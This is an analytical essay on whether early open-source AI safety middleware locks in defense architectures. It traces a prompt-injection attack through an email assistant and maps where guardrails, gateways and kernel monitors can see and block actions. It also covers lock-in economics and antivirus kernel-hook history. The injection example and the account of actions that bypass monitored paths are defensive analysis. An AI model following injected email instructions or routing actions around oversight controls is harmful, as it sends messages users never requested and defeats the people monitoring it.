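# How early open-source safety middleware locks in the architecture of AI defenses

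## What safety middleware is and where it can be attached

Safety middleware is software that sits between an AI model and its users, data or tools, inspects what passes, and can block or change it. Most of it serves large language models, which read and write text. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) lists user interfaces, databases and modules that process input and output among the usual parts of a product built on such a model. Middleware can go between almost any two parts of the product.

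A guardrail is one check that safety middleware runs, such as a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) that flags a dangerous prompt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes guardrails as filters on both what the user sends and what the model returns. It also describes gateways that combine several such components. A gateway is a proxy that all requests to a model or tool pass through.

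Many of the early tools are open source, so anyone can install them for free and build on them. Each tool attaches at a particular place in a system and can use only the information that reaches that place. If the first popular tools determine where checks go, they may also determine which of the stronger defenses now in research ever reach users.

### One request through an email assistant

An agent is an AI model that acts in steps by calling tools such as a file editor or an email service. A simple example is an email assistant that can search a mailbox, read messages and send new ones. Its main weakness is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. For example, an attacker might email the victim a command in white letters on a white background. Microsoft (2025) counts prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities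 reported to it.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest on a simulated assistant of this kind. The 839 participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message its user had not asked for. In the easiest level, the user asks for a summary of the two most recent emails, one of which comes from the attacker. That request is a convenient example to trace through a system.

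The request for a summary starts as user input. A check at this point finds nothing wrong, because the request is harmless and the attack is in the mailbox.

Next the application code fetches the two emails, joins them to the user's request and prepares the combined text for the model. Until the join, the program holds the user's words and the stranger's words separately. Afterwards, their origins are lost unless the program marks them in the text or keeps a separate record. Some research defenses depend on that record. Microsoft's FIDES, for instance, uses information-flow control to label data and refuse actions that the labels forbid.

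Outside code usually enters the application through a hook, a function that the program calls at a fixed point so that the code can inspect or stop what happens next. LangChain is a popular framework for building agents, and its documentation page *Custom middleware* lists six hooks. Two run at the start and end of the agent's whole run, two run before and after each model call, one wraps each model call, and one wraps each tool call. Code at a hook can rewrite the model's instructions, skip a call or end the run. Makers of guardrails fit their products to these hooks. NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit plugs into LangChain just before and after each model call, according to the company's *Agent Middleware*, so in that setup it works with whatever LangChain makes available at those two points.

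The assembled text may then pass through a gateway. A check there can read everything sent to the model and everything it returns, and much of its appeal is that a company can install it without changing the application's code. But the check receives the text after it has been combined, so it has to infer which part came from an outside source.

Middleware at the model server, the machine that runs the model, can also read activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing text. TaskTracker, one of the defenses in the email contest, compares the activations from before and after the model reads the outside data, and uses a simple classifier on the difference to detect whether the model has drifted from the user's task. Only someone who runs the model can do this, because customers who rent a closed model over the internet get back little besides text. *A Different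 Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these services withhold even the probability scores that developers need for standard measures of accuracy.

Suppose the injection works, and the model's output now contains a tool call to send an email with specific content to a specific address. Such calls often travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting models to tools that Anthropic released in November 2024. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) puts the number of tools that support it at over 170,000. A check on the tool call can read the tool's name and arguments, and it can also pause and ask a person. For example, Microsoft's assistant in Outlook drafts the email, but the user has to approve and send it.

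Vendors sometimes decide themselves where safety middleware can be attached. Microsoft's *guardrails overview* for its Foundry cloud platform lists four points for agents (user input, tool call, tool response and final output). When a guardrail detects a risk in an agent, the only response Foundry supports is to annotate and block. The guardrails apply only to agents that customers develop in Microsoft's agent service.

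Finally, the operating system carries out the action. Sending an email means opening a network connection, and reading an attachment means opening a file. Programs request these operations through system calls, and a check at this level can refuse a call or kill the process that made it. It cannot determine whether the user wanted the email sent, because the information available at this level is a process number and a network address, not the user's request for a summary.

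Reading at a point and acting there are separate powers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "mediation" for being present and evaluating what happens, and "enforcement" for blocking, modifying, deflecting or rolling back. An integration point, then, is a place in a system where someone can attach a defense, together with the data available there and the actions possible there. The email assistant has six:

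| Integration point | What a check can read | What it can do | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's own request | Block, rewrite, ask the user to confirm | The application's developer |
| Application hook | The conversation so far, and the source of each piece of text if the program keeps track | Block, rewrite, end the run, ask a person | The developer, within the hooks that the framework offers |
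| Gateway | Full text of the requests and replies that pass through it | Block, rewrite, log | The company that runs the proxy |
| Model server | Activations, as well as the text | Flag or stop a reply | Whoever runs the model; for a closed model, its vendor |
| Tool call | The tool's name, arguments and result | Block, change the arguments, ask a person | The agent's developer, or the cloud service that hosts the agent |
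| Operating system | System calls: files, connections, processes | Refuse the call, kill the process | The machine's administrator |

The attachment points overlap somewhat. A tool call, for example, can go through a hook inside the agent, a gateway on the way to the tool, or both.

Researchers can partly measure how much a check misses because of its position. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them each arrangement of controls covers. A gateway for tool calls over the web checks one path for certain. The agent's own permission system checks five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13. Most of these results come from reasoning about designs, since the test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths.

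In measured runs, Toyoda and colleagues had an agent perform 15 fixed actions, seven of which were tool calls. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly. A kernel-level tool checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Its result depends on which kernel events it monitors, and a tool that monitored more of them could check more actions. In both cases, the missed actions never reached the controls, so they were not evaluated incorrectly but not evaluated at all.

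The systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified tend to attach where coverage is narrow. Gateways are the largest group, and only one product enforces policy in the kernel. These figures count products, based mostly on their documentation, so they do not measure how many companies run each one.

The kernel position covers the most paths but has the least information about each. Text classifiers can overlook whether an action is reversible. In an example from *AgentTrust* (2026), a content classifier bases its verdict on a command that deletes every file on a machine on the surrounding text, without considering that the command can't be undone.

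### Path dependence, lock-in and de facto standards

Railways are a familiar example of how an early choice can stick. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges, or distances between the two rails. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), one gauge replaced the others largely because the Union's victory accelerated its use.

This is path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present merits. The winning gauge became a de facto standard, a design that others must fit because most users already have it, whether or not an official body has adopted it. Companies had to build new locomotives for that width.

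Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which users keep an inferior option because anyone who switched alone would lose more than they gained. Suppose another track width were better. A single railway that switched to it would lose every through train, so it and its neighbors would all keep the old width. If no other width were better, the country would not be locked in and would simply have a useful standard.

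The same goes for guardrails. François and colleagues report that the lack of standardization among open safety tools costs developers time and money, and that the tools duplicate one another and often fail to work together. A common place to plug in checks would help, and would be a problem only if it kept out something better.

### Three conditions that can each fail

The claim that early safety middleware locks in the architecture of AI defenses needs all of the following to be true:

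1. The early tool spread for reasons other than protective strength.
2. Its integration point excludes a stronger defense that exists.
3. Switching costs keep the tool in place once that defense is ready.

There is some reason to think that safety tools spread more because they were easy to adopt than because they stopped the most attacks. François and colleagues write that the main advantage of narrow measures such as content filtering is that they fit established practice and need no significant changes to the development pipeline. This is the judgment of experts at a workshop, and adoption data would be better evidence. Tools that spread this way can still be useful, since a mediocre check may well protect more people than an excellent one if more people install it.

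The second condition is the hardest to establish, and it is easy to assume it holds without noticing. One has to name the stronger defense, show that it is stronger, and show that the tool's integration point excludes it.

Sometimes a better defense fits in the same place as the one it replaces. In the email contest, text classifiers caught between 60% and 68% of attacks, while a language model that the organizers prompted to look for injections caught 99.4%. Both worked from text, so a company could replace a weak text filter at its gateway with a strong one.

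In other cases, something other than the middleware keeps the better defense out. Customers of a closed model can't read its activations because the vendor doesn't provide them, whether or not guardrail toolkits exist. Using one integration point also doesn't rule out using another. A system can have both a gateway filter and a kernel-level monitor, and Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers. An early tool could still make adding a second one less likely by using up the budget or making managers feel safe, but that effect is weaker than exclusion and needs its own evidence. In some areas, a better defense may not exist yet. Bucknall and colleagues note that many security problems of agents still lack robust technical solutions.

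MCP provides the closest thing to direct evidence of switching costs. In April 2026, the firm OX Security disclosed that when a program launches an MCP tool server on the same machine, it passes a command from its configuration to the operating system without validating it. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to launch, but as Bucknall and colleagues explain, this would have broken the way every existing server of this type starts. Anthropic declined to treat the problem as a flaw in MCP, saying that the protocol assumes a trustworthy configuration and leaves safeguards to the application's developer. Given that explanation, the decision can't be attributed simply to switching costs, although the fix would clearly have imposed them.

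A study of MCP servers that require authorization found that 96.6% of those it tested had a flaw in how they register new clients. In November 2025 the protocol moved to a different registration method but kept the older, weaker one as a fallback for compatibility.

MCP, however, is a protocol, so the people at both ends of a connection have to follow it. A text filter inside one company's application places no requirements on anyone else, and the company can replace it whenever it likes. The third condition is therefore probably much easier to meet for shared interfaces than for individual guardrails.

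### How far history can stand in for evidence

The claim has no research literature of its own. The closest idea is the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives (*The Hardware Lottery*, 2020). *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) drew on interviews with language researchers and found that as the field settled on shared software, it also settled on the methods that software made easy. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends the argument to the AI tools that programmers now use. These works are about which methods researchers and developers adopt, so their conclusions may not apply to which defenses companies deploy.

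Much of the case therefore has to rest on older security software, such as web encryption. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the technical pieces of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, were in place by 2000. But in 2017, half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Certificates cost money and were hard to set up, and sites faced almost no consequences for going without them. HTTPS became widespread only after free certificates, browser warnings and a mandate for US federal websites.

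This shows that a working defense can go unused for most of two decades for reasons unrelated to its quality. It also suggests what to look for in AI, such as expensive or difficult setup and defaults that favor the old way. It can't show how often this happens, because the examples that come to mind are the ones where change stalled, and few people write histories of an interface that everyone replaced easily.

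It also doesn't settle whether AI will go the same way. Bucknall and colleagues set out the differences alongside the similarities, and they state that they have not shown any existing security deficit in MCP. One difference is speed. MCP had over 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. This makes early lock-in more likely, since a design can become standard before anyone has finished testing the alternatives. Another difference is that companies constantly update the models, so the attacks change within months, and a model update can also improve security without a change to the protocol. This may work against lock-in, because teams that keep changing models have regular opportunities to change the software around them.

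It is also unclear how much of a standard exists to lock in. François and colleagues described the open safety tools of 2025 as fragmented. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed the lack of agreed AI security standards as a problem and warned that organizations had no common basis for deciding what "secure" means for an agent.

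## How an early lead can become permanent

A technology can take a whole market because a few early users happened to choose it. The economist W. Brian Arthur gives the standard account in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which describes two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment.

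### A race between two tools

Suppose two open-source guardrail toolkits, A and B, come out in the same month. Half of the developers who need one prefer A, perhaps because it suits their programming language, and half prefer B. Each developer values their preferred toolkit at 10 and the other at 8. Each existing user of a toolkit adds 1 to its value, because users report bugs and write rules that others can copy. The developers arrive in random order.

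At first, developers all choose whichever of A and B they prefer. When A has two users and B has none, both are worth 10 to a developer who prefers B, and we assume that developer chooses B in a tie. When A has three users and B has none, A is worth 11 to that developer and B is worth 10, so the developer chooses A. Only the gap in users matters, so the developer would also choose A if it had 13 users and B had 10. Once A leads by three users, every later developer chooses it.

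The race takes nine arrivals on average. After the first arrival, one toolkit leads by one. The next two arrivals both choose the leader with a chance of one in four, and that ends the race. Any other pair of choices leaves one of the toolkits ahead by one again. It therefore takes four pairs on average to end the race, so the total is 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* analyzes a version in which users who find the two toolkits equally good choose at random, which lowers the average to six and a third.

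A small head start helps a lot in a race this short. If A has one user before the others arrive, it wins two times out of three, and with two users it wins five times out of six.

The result depends heavily on how much value each user adds. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the field, reproduces Arthur's own numbers, which are also 10 and 8 but with one extra point for every ten users. If the value rises smoothly at that rate, a toolkit needs a lead of 21 users, and the race takes 441 arrivals on average. If extra users add nothing, nobody has a reason to abandon their preference, and each toolkit ends up with about half the market.

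So it matters how one company's use of a safety tool affects the tool's value to the next company. The benefit is probably large for a shared protocol such as MCP, since everyone's agents can use each new tool that supports it. For a text filter inside one company's application, the benefit may be very small. Popularity could even make a filter less effective, because attackers have more reason to practice against one that everybody uses. Nobody seems to have measured these effects, and the model gives opposite predictions depending on whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

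The benefits of popularity can also run out. The ten-thousandth user of a toolkit probably finds few new bugs. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the same work, notes that two technologies can share a market if their gains from adoption level off. Arthur also explains why the timing of an intervention matters. Once everyone has started choosing A, each new adopter increases its advantage, so a small subsidy for B achieves nothing.

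A and B were equally good, so this is path dependence without lock-in.

### A better tool that nobody picks

Now suppose that A, worth 10 by itself, already has 50 users when a much stronger toolkit appears. The newcomer is worth 40 by itself and has no users. This time, let existing users benefit whenever someone joins them, as they do on a telephone network. (In Arthur's model, each user's payoff is fixed on the day of adoption.) The 51st developer faces these values:

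| Situation | Value of the incumbent | Value of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses alone | 10 + 50 = 60 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
| All 51 developers choose the same toolkit | 10 + 50 = 60 | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| The developer chooses alone, with a compatible adapter | 10 + 50 = 60 | 40 + 50 = 90 |

Without an adapter the developer takes the incumbent, and so does the next one. All of them would gain 30 if they moved together.

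Not all of them would need persuading. If all 51 use the incumbent, the first to leave goes from 60 points to 40, a loss of 20. The second loses 18, because the incumbent has shrunk by one user and the newcomer has grown by one. The eleventh breaks even, and everyone after that gains. The first ten lose a total of 110 points when they move, but the whole group gains 1,530 once everyone has switched.

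*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies this problem of the installed base, the users a product already has. When a transition must be gradual, the first users to switch suffer more than their share of the incompatibility. This can cause "excess inertia", in which a better standard fails to take over. The paper also describes the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which a change leaves some users stranded. In the example, the last developer on the old toolkit is stranded with a tool worth 10.

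Whether developers get trapped in an inferior standard depends heavily on how much they know about each other. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, find that firms with identical preferences and complete information never do. If the 51 developers decide in turn and each cares only about the final result, the last one will certainly move once the other 50 have. The one before foresees this and moves too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But if the developers are unsure what the others want, each may wait for someone else to move, even when all of them would like to switch.

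An adapter lets a developer switch without waiting for others. If the newcomer can run every rule and plug-in written for the incumbent, it is worth 90 to a developer who switches alone. Even a partial adapter makes switching the better choice if it carries over more than 40% of the benefit of the incumbent's users. Some encryption libraries won users this way. Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that dominant firms often profit from incompatibility and probably seek it too often, and they favor public policy that promotes compatibility. Open source should help, because anyone can read the incumbent's code and write an adapter.

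But an adapter can only pass on what the old interface supplies. If the incumbent's hook exposes only text, an adapter can't support a defense that needs the model's activations. The choice of integration point could therefore do more lasting damage than the choice of product.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 of these machines, and rivals soon sold typewriters without type bars. One rival layout had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without type bars began to offer QWERTY too.

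David's explanation has three parts. First, typists had to know the layout of the machines they used. Second, each QWERTY machine in an office made the layout more useful to learn, and each trained typist made the machine more useful to buy. Third, skills were hard to undo. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's layout from the beginning. A manufacturer could change its keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

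David also argued that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak had patented a different layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining a typist on it would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), criticizes the Navy study, in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75% faster and 18 others given more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. The study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. According to a later researcher, the experiment was run by Lieutenant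 Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak layout.

A better-controlled test for the US government in the 1950s had the opposite result. Ten typists, practicing four hours a day, needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed on the new layout. When they and a matched group of QWERTY typists then trained further, the QWERTY group improved faster.

This refutes the claim of a ten-day payback, but not David's whole account. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing schools, which was central to David's argument. He also cites ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. So QWERTY may well have become the standard because of its history, with a loss of efficiency too small to justify retraining everyone.

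Newer evidence also suggests that the original choice was a good one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) describes a count of how often typing a book by Mark Twain would use neighboring type bars in succession. On the early machine, QWERTY produced 146 such pairs, and Dvorak's layout would have produced 2,358. Galbraith and Kay think QWERTY has survived for reasons other than path dependence, and they note that people can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software but mostly don't. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who switched would still have to relearn how to type.

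The Navy study is the part of this story most relevant to AI defenses. Economists cited it for years as proof that a better option existed, though apparently few of them had read it. The same could happen with a supposedly stronger AI defense, so it is worth checking who tested it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the argument between the two sides comes from using one term for several situations. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees of path dependence:

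- In the first degree, an early choice persists and does no harm. Two equally good toolkits compete, and one of them wins by chance.
- In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- In the third degree, the outcome is inferior and also remediable. People knew, or know now, of a better option and a feasible way to reach it, and they still don't take it.

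In their view, only the third degree is a market failure, and proving one takes a lot of evidence. The alternative must be better even after subtracting every cost of moving, including the cost of getting everyone to agree, and someone must have had the information to see this. Anyone claiming a market failure must also explain why nobody made money by organizing the move. In the example above, an owner of the newcomer could pay the first ten developers 110 points to switch and charge later users part of the 1,530 points they gain.

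Liebowitz and Margolis use the videocassette as an example of a market that corrected itself. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, two years before RCA brought VHS to the United States. VHS tapes ran longer, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax there. Betamax's early lead made little difference because consumers could see that VHS tapes ran longer and the companies behind VHS had money to promote it. Liebowitz and Margolis knew of no convincing case of the third degree.

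In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up competing products and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior one, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

The best candidate for a third-degree case may be Britain's small coal wagons, which Puffert discusses at length. Railways there used them until the mid-twentieth century, although the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The collieries owned many of the wagons, regulations protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The railways switched only after the government nationalized them and the coal mines. The wagons may still not count as third-degree, because Scott did not work out whether the gains would have covered the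 cost of changing the regulations.

Puffert argues that a test this strict excludes most of the interesting cases. People who choose a new technology rarely know how it will develop, and a second-degree mistake can do just as much harm. This seems right, and it applies to safety middleware. A company that installed a text filter before anyone had a practical alternative made no error. If that filter later gets in the way of something better, the harm is real, but blaming the company would be silly, and it is more useful to keep later changes easy.

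Third-degree path dependence is still possible for open-source tools. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on an owner who pays early users to switch and profits later, but a volunteer project that gives its software away has no such owner. Arthur's model likewise assumes technologies that nobody owns or promotes. Large companies back many AI safety tools, so this assumption fits some tools better than others.

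### Buyers who cannot see what they are getting

So far we have assumed the developers know the newcomer is worth 40, but with security products they usually don't know the value. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compare the software market to George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so only bad cars are left and the price falls toward $1,000. Anderson and Moore argue that security works in much the same way. Buyers can't check a vendor's claims, so they won't pay extra for protection, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. Often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is.

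Open-source software is free, so its price can't fall, but developers still have to spend time on it. They can see at once how long a toolkit takes to install and how much it slows their application. They can't easily see how many attacks it would miss, and a month without a detected attack looks the same whether the filter is excellent or useless. In the example, if developers think the newcomer is worth 10, like the incumbent, even a perfect adapter only brings it level with the incumbent at 60, and nobody has a reason to switch.

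Public tests help buyers compare defenses. The email contest tested its defenses against the same attacks, and the differences were large enough for any buyer to notice. But such results go out of date as attackers adapt, so buyers would need new ones regularly. Regulation can also replace buyers' judgment. If a rule requires some product of a certain type, buyers have a reason to pick the one that auditors already know, as happened with web application firewalls.

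Some defenses are also at a disadvantage because they do nothing for the first person to install them. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) examined this problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. DNSSEC, for example, adds signatures to the system that translates website names into network addresses. Signing a name achieves little until other people's computers check signatures, and checking achieves little until people sign, so it is reasonable for everyone to wait.

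SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer securely, avoided this problem because an organization could install it on both ends of its own connections and benefit immediately, whatever others did. An AI defense that a company can run entirely inside its own agent can likewise spread one company at a time. If a defense needs other companies to label their data or change their tools, it will probably need a mandate, a subsidy or some benefit that first adopters get before others join.

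### Why interfaces outlast the software on either side

Engineers often draw the internet as an hourglass. Many applications, such as email and video, are at the top, and many kinds of physical network are at the bottom. The Internet Protocol, which nearly everything uses, is the narrow middle. It has hardly changed, while the applications and networks around it have changed constantly. Its replacement, IPv6, has run alongside the older version since the 1990s.

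Saamer Akhshabi and Constantine Dovrolis (2011) tried to explain this shape in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*. They simulated protocols arranged in layers, where each protocol's value comes from the protocols above that use it. Protocols in the same layer compete for the same users, and a protocol that falls too far behind its competitors dies. The simulation produced an hourglass under a wide range of settings. A protocol in the narrow middle survives because so much depends on it, while a challenger starts with almost nothing above it. The survivors were not necessarily the best designs. Because the simulation's rules are simple, it shows only that competition could have produced the pattern.

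*On the Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2019) describes a tradeoff in designing the middle layer. An interface that provides less is easier to implement on many different systems, but it can support fewer applications. A hook that passes only a string of text is one such interface. Almost any AI system can provide it, which helps it spread, but it leaves out what some stronger defenses need.

If this carries over to AI, the hooks and protocols that guardrails plug into would be the last thing to change, because they are in the middle of the hourglass, with many models on one side and many checks or tools on the other. But a framework's maintainers can also extend an interface. For example, they can add a field that records where each piece of text came from without breaking the programs that ignore it. A poor interface is therefore a lasting obstacle only if they can't or won't extend it.

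### When tools steer research

All of this assumes that the better defense already exists. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* suggests that the available tools can also affect which ideas researchers develop. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly for the results to impress many people. Graphics chips, developed for video games, suited these methods very well. In 2012 a team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

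Software can have a similar effect. Hooker notes that the programming languages popular in AI research through the 1980s, Lisp and Prolog, suited systems built from logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Researchers try an idea more often when it fits their tools, so it improves faster, and then people build more tools for it. This is the same feedback Arthur described, but among researchers instead of customers.

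A researcher with a new way to classify prompts can test it today on any model that returns text, while someone with an idea for tracking the source of each sentence may first have to rebuild an agent framework. This difference very likely influences what people study. Still, Hooker's essay relies on historical examples and cannot count the good ideas that failed for lack of suitable hardware, since most left no trace. It also doesn't show that neural networks would have won much earlier on better hardware, because they needed large datasets too.

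The comparison with safety middleware is also loose. Designing a new chip takes years and a great deal of money, whereas a graduate student might add a hook to an open-source framework in a few weeks, and researchers often do this. The lottery probably has a stronger effect where researchers lack access that only a model's owner can grant.

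## Antivirus: the operating system decides what a defender can see

Antivirus vendors have always depended on access that operating system makers grant. On Windows, Microsoft decides which events a third-party program can watch and which it can stop, and it has changed those rules several times since 2005. The vendors' reactions suggest how hard it is to move a defense from one integration point to another.

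### Scanning a file as it opens

When a user double-clicks a program that arrived by email, Windows receives a request to open the file. Before it reaches the file system, the request passes through a filter driver, which is code that the antivirus vendor has installed in the kernel. According to OSR, a consultancy that specializes in Windows drivers, the filter suspends the request while it or, more likely, an ordinary program working with it scans the file. If the scan finds a virus, the filter can cancel the request, and the program never starts. Otherwise the request goes through, and the user notices at most a short delay. This process is called on-access scanning. Antivirus products began with files, though some also intercept encrypted web traffic.

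The scanner compares the file with signatures of known malware. According to Forde's *A Short History of Antimalware*, the earliest signatures were handwritten instructions about what to look for inside a particular type of file. Later signatures were hashes, which are short strings that an algorithm computes from the whole file. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. The scanner computes the file's hash and looks it up in a list of known malware.

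text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2025) describes security software as sensors and throttles under the control of threat intelligence. In on-access scanning the driver is both sensor and throttle, and the list of signatures is the intelligence. This division made updates easy. When a new virus appeared, the vendor added an entry to the list and left the driver alone. Several early vendors sent out new hashes in a weekly fax. Email replaced the fax, and automatic downloads eventually replaced email.

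Attackers began to write malware that changes slightly with each copy, so that each copy has a new hash. The lists of malware hashes grew too long for customers' computers, so vendors kept the full lists on their own servers. They also trained classifiers to judge a file by its general characteristics, which can catch malware that nobody has listed yet. Both improvements worked at the same integration point, the file hook, so it did not restrict vendors to the methods they started with.

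But a file scanner can't check an attack that never puts malware in a file. Forde writes that by the end of the 2010s, attackers were running malicious code and scripts directly in memory and misusing legitimate programs already on the computer. For example, a document might start PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, and have it download and run something harmful. Every program in the chain is genuine and only the sequence is suspicious, so a defender has to know which program started which and what each one did next.

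### How vendors came to modify the kernel

For a long time Windows offered few official ways to get that information, so vendors made their own. The kernel keeps a table of the services that programs can request, such as opening a file or starting a process. Each entry holds the address of the code that performs the service. A driver can replace that address with the address of its own function. The kernel then runs that function whenever a program requests the service, and the function can pass the request on or refuse it.

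*Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* (Seltzer, 2006) includes an explanation by Mark Russinovich, who developed the technique for Windows with a colleague in 1996 for a monitoring tool. Antivirus companies adopted it, and so did people who wanted to hide software from the computer's owner. The best-known case was Sony's copy protection for music CDs.

Vendors used the technique even where an official route existed. Skywing's *What Were They Thinking?* examined a Kaspersky security suite that appeared to use the standard file filter but also replaced the code behind a dozen kernel services. Some replacements intercepted file access a second time, and others protected the scanner from programs that tried to shut it down. Kaspersky's code didn't properly check the values it received, so a program with no special privileges could crash the computer.

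### PatchGuard and the dispute of 2006

Microsoft ended kernel patching on 64-bit Windows with Kernel Patch Protection (PatchGuard), which shuts the computer down if it finds that anything has modified the kernel's code or certain important tables. Field's *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* explains that Microsoft objected to patching because it made Windows unstable and because malware increasingly used it to hide.

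Some vendors wanted an exception for trusted companies. Field replied that Windows had no reliable way to tell trusted software from malware, and that an attacker could bundle a trusted product with malicious code.

According to Cherry (2007), in *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*, PatchGuard had been in 64-bit versions of Windows since May 2005, but few people complained at first because few used those versions. Microsoft never added it to 32-bit Windows, which most people used. Field attributes this to compatibility with existing software, while Seltzer says more bluntly that Microsoft was accommodating vendors like McAfee that had come to rely on patching. Either explanation is good evidence of switching costs, because Microsoft thought patching was dangerous but tolerated it where many installed products depended on it, and banned it only on a platform that still had few users.

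The argument became public in 2006, shortly before the release of Windows Vista. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports that McAfee bought a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times accusing Microsoft of shutting security firms out of vital parts of the system. Symantec spokesperson Cris Paden called PatchGuard "a good idea, but it shuts us out" and asked for official interfaces instead. European competition officials were also questioning Microsoft.

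Ben Fathi of Microsoft answered that most antivirus products already used supported interfaces, and that the others broke every time Microsoft changed the kernel. Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006) also quotes a consultant at Sophos, a British competitor, who said the company didn't feel locked out of anything.

Everyone involved had a commercial interest, including Microsoft, which had its own security service. Microsoft did not exempt that service from PatchGuard, but the Gartner analysts quoted by IT World Canada saw "a legitimate concern" and pointed out that Microsoft's products were unaffected because they lacked the features PatchGuard blocked.

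According to *What PatchGuard Really Breaks* (Seltzer, 2006), firewalls and ordinary file scanning were unaffected, but host intrusion prevention was not. Host intrusion prevention watches running programs and blocks dangerous actions. It has to monitor how programs create processes, change memory and load code, and vendors had no supported way to do key parts of this on 64-bit Windows. The official interfaces therefore supported file scanning, the older defense, but not a newer one that could cover some of its gaps.

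This nearly meets the second condition for lock-in, that an integration point excludes a stronger defense. However, the exclusion affected a small share of computers, and it came from a Microsoft decision rather than from the popularity of file scanners.

The vendors' best argument, which one of them made to Seltzer, was that some day a threat would appear that only a kernel patch could stop, and customers would be unprotected for months while Microsoft wrote a new interface. Seltzer doubted that this was realistic and thought it amounted to an argument for a less secure Windows. But supported interfaces do have a real drawback, because any defender who relies on a platform's hooks, including the companies that now sell antivirus for AI agents, has to wait for the platform's owner before trying something the hooks don't allow.

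### The official interfaces

Microsoft published draft interfaces in December 2006. According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs*, they drew on feedback from 26 security vendors and covered areas such as memory, the loading of program code and tamper protection. Microsoft still refused to let anyone modify the kernel. The finished interfaces came with Vista's first service pack in early 2008, nearly three years after PatchGuard.

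Developers could then register for a callback whenever a process started. *Process vigilance via PsSetCreateProcessNotifyRoutineEx*, by winprogger, recommends this method because PatchGuard had made the old hooks unworkable. Another new interface covered handles, the references a program uses to access other processes and similar objects. Ionescu, a specialist in Windows internals, found a preview of it "rather disappointing". It let a driver filter the creation and duplication of handles, while the kernel's internal version also covered opening and inheriting them. But Ionescu noted that Microsoft had clearly designed the interface to allow more operations later.

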